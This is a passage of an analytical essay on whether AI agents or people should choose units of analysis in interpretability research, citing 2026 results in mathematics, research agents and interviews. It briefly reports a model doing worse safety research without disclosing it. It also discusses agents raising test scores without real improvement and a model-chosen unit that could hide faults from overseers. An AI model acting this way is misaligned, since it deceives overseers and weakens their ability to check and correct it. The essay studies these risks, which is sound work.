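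The length of tasks that models can complete is a rough measure of how fast they are improving. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that this length has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, seven more doublings would take 28 months and reach 1,536 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. A person might well spend that long developing a new unit. But a software task comes with a way to tell when it is finished, and the trend is weak evidence about work that doesn't.

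OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI could meet it with a system that does excellent research using units that people supply.

Some AI systems already need little from people beyond a problem to solve. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a group of agents that, given a problem, forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises its methods. On problems from papers at leading conferences, its solutions consistently beat the best human ones. AI reviewers also rated its papers above the human papers, but this is weaker evidence because AI judges did badly in the novelty studies described earlier.

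### New constructions in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can invent something conceptual comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

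The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reaction, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code is a redundant way of writing information. A noise test typically compares the code's contents at a randomly chosen place with its contents at a slightly altered place. Moshkovitz would have expected the long code or the short code, but she recognised neither.

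A code's role in such a proof is similar to a unit's role in an explanation, because it determines what the rest of the argument can express. The proof is therefore better evidence about concepts than a faster program would be. But complexity theorists had built proofs around codes and tests for decades, so the model invented a strange new example of a familiar kind of object. On the scale of contributions used for interpretability agents, that would fall between adjusting a known kind of unit and proposing a new kind.

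People were also still inventing their own codes. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students, Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo, had used a new code to prove a related but weaker conjecture. They posted their 95-page manuscript within three days of hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

Other results resemble the Unique Games proof. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* collected records of discoveries in many fields, including the exponent that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010, all by people, had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. Two months later OpenAI's release lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as those six combined. Aaronson describes the approach as completely different from earlier ones.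 The release also includes a positive answer to a question that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, when most of their colleagues expected the answer to be no. Such results would be hard to get just by continuing along the lines that experts already favoured.

A person may contribute very little to the prompt. METR quotes an account in which a non-mathematician at Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that generic prompts can hide the expertise used to choose the problem, train the model and verify the solution. For a famous conjecture, mathematicians have spent decades deciding that the question is worth answering and stating it exactly. Interpretability also has open problems, but the question of how to divide up a network is not a statement that anyone could prove.

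### Why people might lead for longer

Ege Erdil expects a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Full automation includes much more than choosing units, so agents could overtake people at that task well before 2040.

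A more direct reason to expect people to lead for longer is that agents' ideas tend to stay close to what they have read. Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and keep making small changes that raise the score. They give this as a reason for building *The Agentic Scientist*, a system that people can steer, but they don't measure the radius.

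In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, which other agents then tried to carry out. Three AI reviewers judged how each completed experiment related to its paper.

| What the experiment did | Share |
|---|---|
| Built on the paper | 66% |
| Checked one of its claims | 24% |
| Opened a direction that the paper only suggested | 5% |

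The remaining experiments either repeated or varied the paper's work, or the reviewers disagreed about them. On one paper, all eight set-ups of the four larger models began by checking the same argument in the same way. The study's design partly explains this, because each agent started from a single paper and each experiment had to fit into 45 minutes on one GPU. Kanke also had no human comparison group, and most experiments people think of after reading a paper probably extend it too.

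Two of the six models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced two thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered non-obvious extensions of the paper. A narrow range of ideas may therefore be a weakness of particular models that later ones won't share.

Developers who work with agents report similar problems. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that begin with diverse ideas but end up searching through settings. The agents also misjudge what is new, and Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough. *Atria Dawn* (2026), written by the developers of a new AI model, reports that new pipelines and workflows still came from researchers who prompted agents towards them, and that models struggled to tell which early findings deserved more work.

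One result from *The Agentic Scientist* itself points the other way. Lange and colleagues gave their system a published method that turns documents into small additions to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions without rereading the documents. For long documents, the method combines separate additions for each chunk of text, and the model then confuses facts from different chunks. Redesigning the network that makes the additions, or changing its training goals, never brought accuracy above 51.7%. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 then let the question determine which additions to use, which raised accuracy to 90.8%, and to 98.0% with two smaller changes. The agent concluded that the problem was in selecting the additions, not in how much information they could hold. It produced a new diagnosis as well as a better score, but on an artificial task where it could use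 the score to check its progress.

OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. An agent that proposes few concepts may therefore be able to propose more.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

The main dispute is about checking whether a unit of analysis is right. Some of OpenAI's proofs, including the one for the Unique Games Conjecture, come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. No program can check a unit of analysis in this way.

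The difference matters most in long arguments. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the agent will usually build on at least one mistake unless it has a proof checker to help it find and repair bad steps. OpenAI's release contains both formally checked proofs and proofs without a formal version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal version "could have issues". Huxiu reports that a day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and patched 14 because of sign errors, which a proof checker such as Lean would reject.

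But Lean checked the theorem, not whether the strange new code was a good concept. The code was justified because it helped prove the theorem, and Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. So mathematicians differ from interpretability researchers in having agreed goals, not in having a test for concepts. They can justify a concept by using it to reach one of those goals.

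Lean could certify that each of the three directions in the two-neuron layer picks out its concept when the concepts occur alone. It could also certify that three of the four poles respond to only one concept each. Both statements are true, but neither shows whether to explain the layer in directions or in poles. When A and B occur together, both of their poles respond, so the poles do as well as the directions. When B and C occur together, neuron 2's output is 0 and neither B's pole nor C's pole responds, while the directions show both concepts. A test can therefore favour directions, but only if somebody has decided that B and C occurring together matters.

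*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Interpretability experiments are fast and cheap, like checks in mathematics, but their results are often inconclusive, like those in biology. Better tests might make the results more conclusive.

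#### What better tests would change

In August, METR found that agents had sped up discovery unevenly across areas where people can easily check results. This suggests that ease of checking is not the only factor.

| Kind of discovery | How people check it | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in software | Exploit the flaw | Sharp rise: OpenSSL had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026 |
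| Mathematical results | Check the proof | Some acceleration: AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists |
| Better algorithms | Measure speed or quality | No clear change in seven series |

A good test doesn't guarantee that agents will do well on it. The chess program Stockfish has a very clean test, in which each new version plays 20,000 games against the same old opponent. Yet a language model was credited in only one change to the program, which made Stockfish 0.6% faster. METR suggests several explanations for such differences. People may have spent much more on AI for finding security flaws, some fields may be harder for language models, and companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. But the fall in the matrix exponent two months later shows that a period without progress can end quickly.

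In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed security flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years later, so the gap may narrow. But agents may also be finding flaws faster than they find important ones. Similarly, many units could pass a test of held-out predictions even though few of them matter.

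Tests could still help, because developers can use them to train models as well as to select results. METR says models may have begun to make discoveries partly because developers shifted from training on human text to training directly against checkable outcomes. If researchers agreed on a score for units, developers could train agents to propose them. But the agents might learn to raise the score without proposing better units, much as better reconstruction of activations has come with worse results on another test of the features.

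For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, because a model can easily produce many ideas but has to find the good ones. Most interviewees at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles.

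One doctoral student argued that nobody can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea before it has had an effect. A researcher at an AI company said that once a model could rank its own answers, human time would no longer limit progress. Both may be right about different kinds of work. A proof checker does much of the ranking for a model, but an agent that proposes units would have to rank them itself.

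Kanke's agents were not good at picking the most valuable experiment from those they proposed. Their top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice, but taking the first experiment the agent had written down worked about as well. Other models acting as judges also gave first place to experiments that were both non-obvious and beyond the paper less often than chance would. An automated judge like this could reject the proposals that a search for new units was meant to find.

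The interviews are over a year old, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The company researchers' optimism about technical work looks more justified now than it did then. The results in mathematics are strong evidence that models can invent strange and useful constructions, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which constructions are worth having when there is no theorem to prove. People's lead in choosing units could therefore be short if researchers agree on tests for them. Without agreed tests, people could keep the lead for some time after agents have become better at nearly everything else, or agents could take it without anyone being able to show that they had.

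### Reasons to keep people in the role

Even if agents become better at proposing units, somebody will still have to answer for claims such as "this model is safe to release". In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to accountability, framing problems and critical judgement.

A conference paper that Lange and colleagues produced with *The Agentic Scientist* shows what accountability can involve. People chose the direction and set rules for what counted as a valid method. The system proposed the mechanisms and drafted the paper. People then checked the code, removed citations that didn't support the text, and changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that the two performed on par. The human authors take responsibility for the whole paper, including the mechanisms the system proposed. Accountability therefore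 gives people a reason to keep the power to reject a unit, but not to propose every unit themselves.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) builds this division into its design. An agent suggests hypotheses, and a scientist edits them, asks for others or picks one to pursue. Before deciding, the scientist can question a separate audit agent about the research so far. The system also has an autonomous mode that skips the scientist, which a laboratory could easily use to save time.

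Because researchers use interpretability to check AI systems, they have a reason specific to this field for keeping people involved. If a model chooses the units people use to inspect it or its successors, a fault in the model could affect what those people can see. Suppose an agent proposes to describe the two-neuron layer along A and B only, with negative readings replaced by zero. When C is present alone, both readings are zero and the layer looks empty, but anyone who still looked at neuron 2 would see −0.87. So even a crude unit that people chose independently can be worth keeping alongside a better one from an agent.

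Human understanding is harder to assess. When OpenAI released its proofs, it appeared to Aaronson that almost none of them had been understood by any person yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI, and used GPT-6 Astra to piece together the properties of one component from claims scattered through the text. Mathematicians can rely on a checked theorem before they understand its proof, but if interpretability is viewed as a basic science, researchers who can't understand an explanation may not have what they were looking for.

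People may also lose the ability to judge units if they stop choosing them. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) discusses mathematician Terence Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. When researchers can hand any question to an AI, they lose their feel for which questions are hard and which are worth answering, which makes it harder to pick out the few with far-reaching consequences. Interpretability researchers could guard against this by still developing some units by hand, even when agents would be quicker.

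All this takes time, so human approval could become the bottleneck, as checking did in case C of the invented project. The delay matters more because the models under study keep changing. If a company replaces its main model every four months and people take a year to accept a new unit, the unit will come from a model three generations old by the time they accept it.

The harm also depends on what else slows down. Anthropic says it would probably be good to slow AI development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, so that safety research could keep up. Slowing only interpretability would make safety research fall further behind. In 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, people raised the fear that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. A rule that people must think of every unit would make this more likely if agents were better at thinking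 of units and developers had no such rule for the rest of their research.

However, a person could keep a good deal of influence over the research with only a few minutes' writing. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, let a coding agent choose its own questions within a research area described in one or two sentences. Over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the questions the agent chose. But a person who can't predict the effect of a change in wording doesn't have much control over those questions.

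The best compromise is probably to let agents propose and test units freely, while people choose the tests and approve any unit that a safety decision depends on. Most units would then not have to wait for approval, and people would focus on the most important ones.

### When human leadership would stop working

Even this limited role could become impractical if units passed the automated tests faster than people could examine them. A team could make the tests stricter or examine only a sample, but at some point test results would determine nearly all the choices. People would still be leading if they understood and controlled the tests.

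A team might keep up with reviewing proposed units without improving the choice of units. It could test this by asking reviewers to choose among older proposals whose value is now known, without telling them the outcomes or where the proposals came from. If their choices were no better than chance, or if adding them to an agent's choices never improved the result, human approval would be a formality. The team could still have good reasons to keep a person accountable, but it should not count that person as a safeguard against bad units.

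Reviewers could also lose their independence. They will increasingly need agents to explain a proposal, rerun its experiments and search for counterexamples. Relying on agents is fine as long as reviewers can compare answers from different models and check some of the results themselves. If every explanation came from copies of the model that proposed the unit, and nobody could use the unit on a new case even after studying it, reviewers would only be confirming that the model's answers were consistent with each other.

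Competition could stop people from leading the choice of units before any of this happened. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A company under that pressure might stop asking people to approve units while people were still better at it than its agents.
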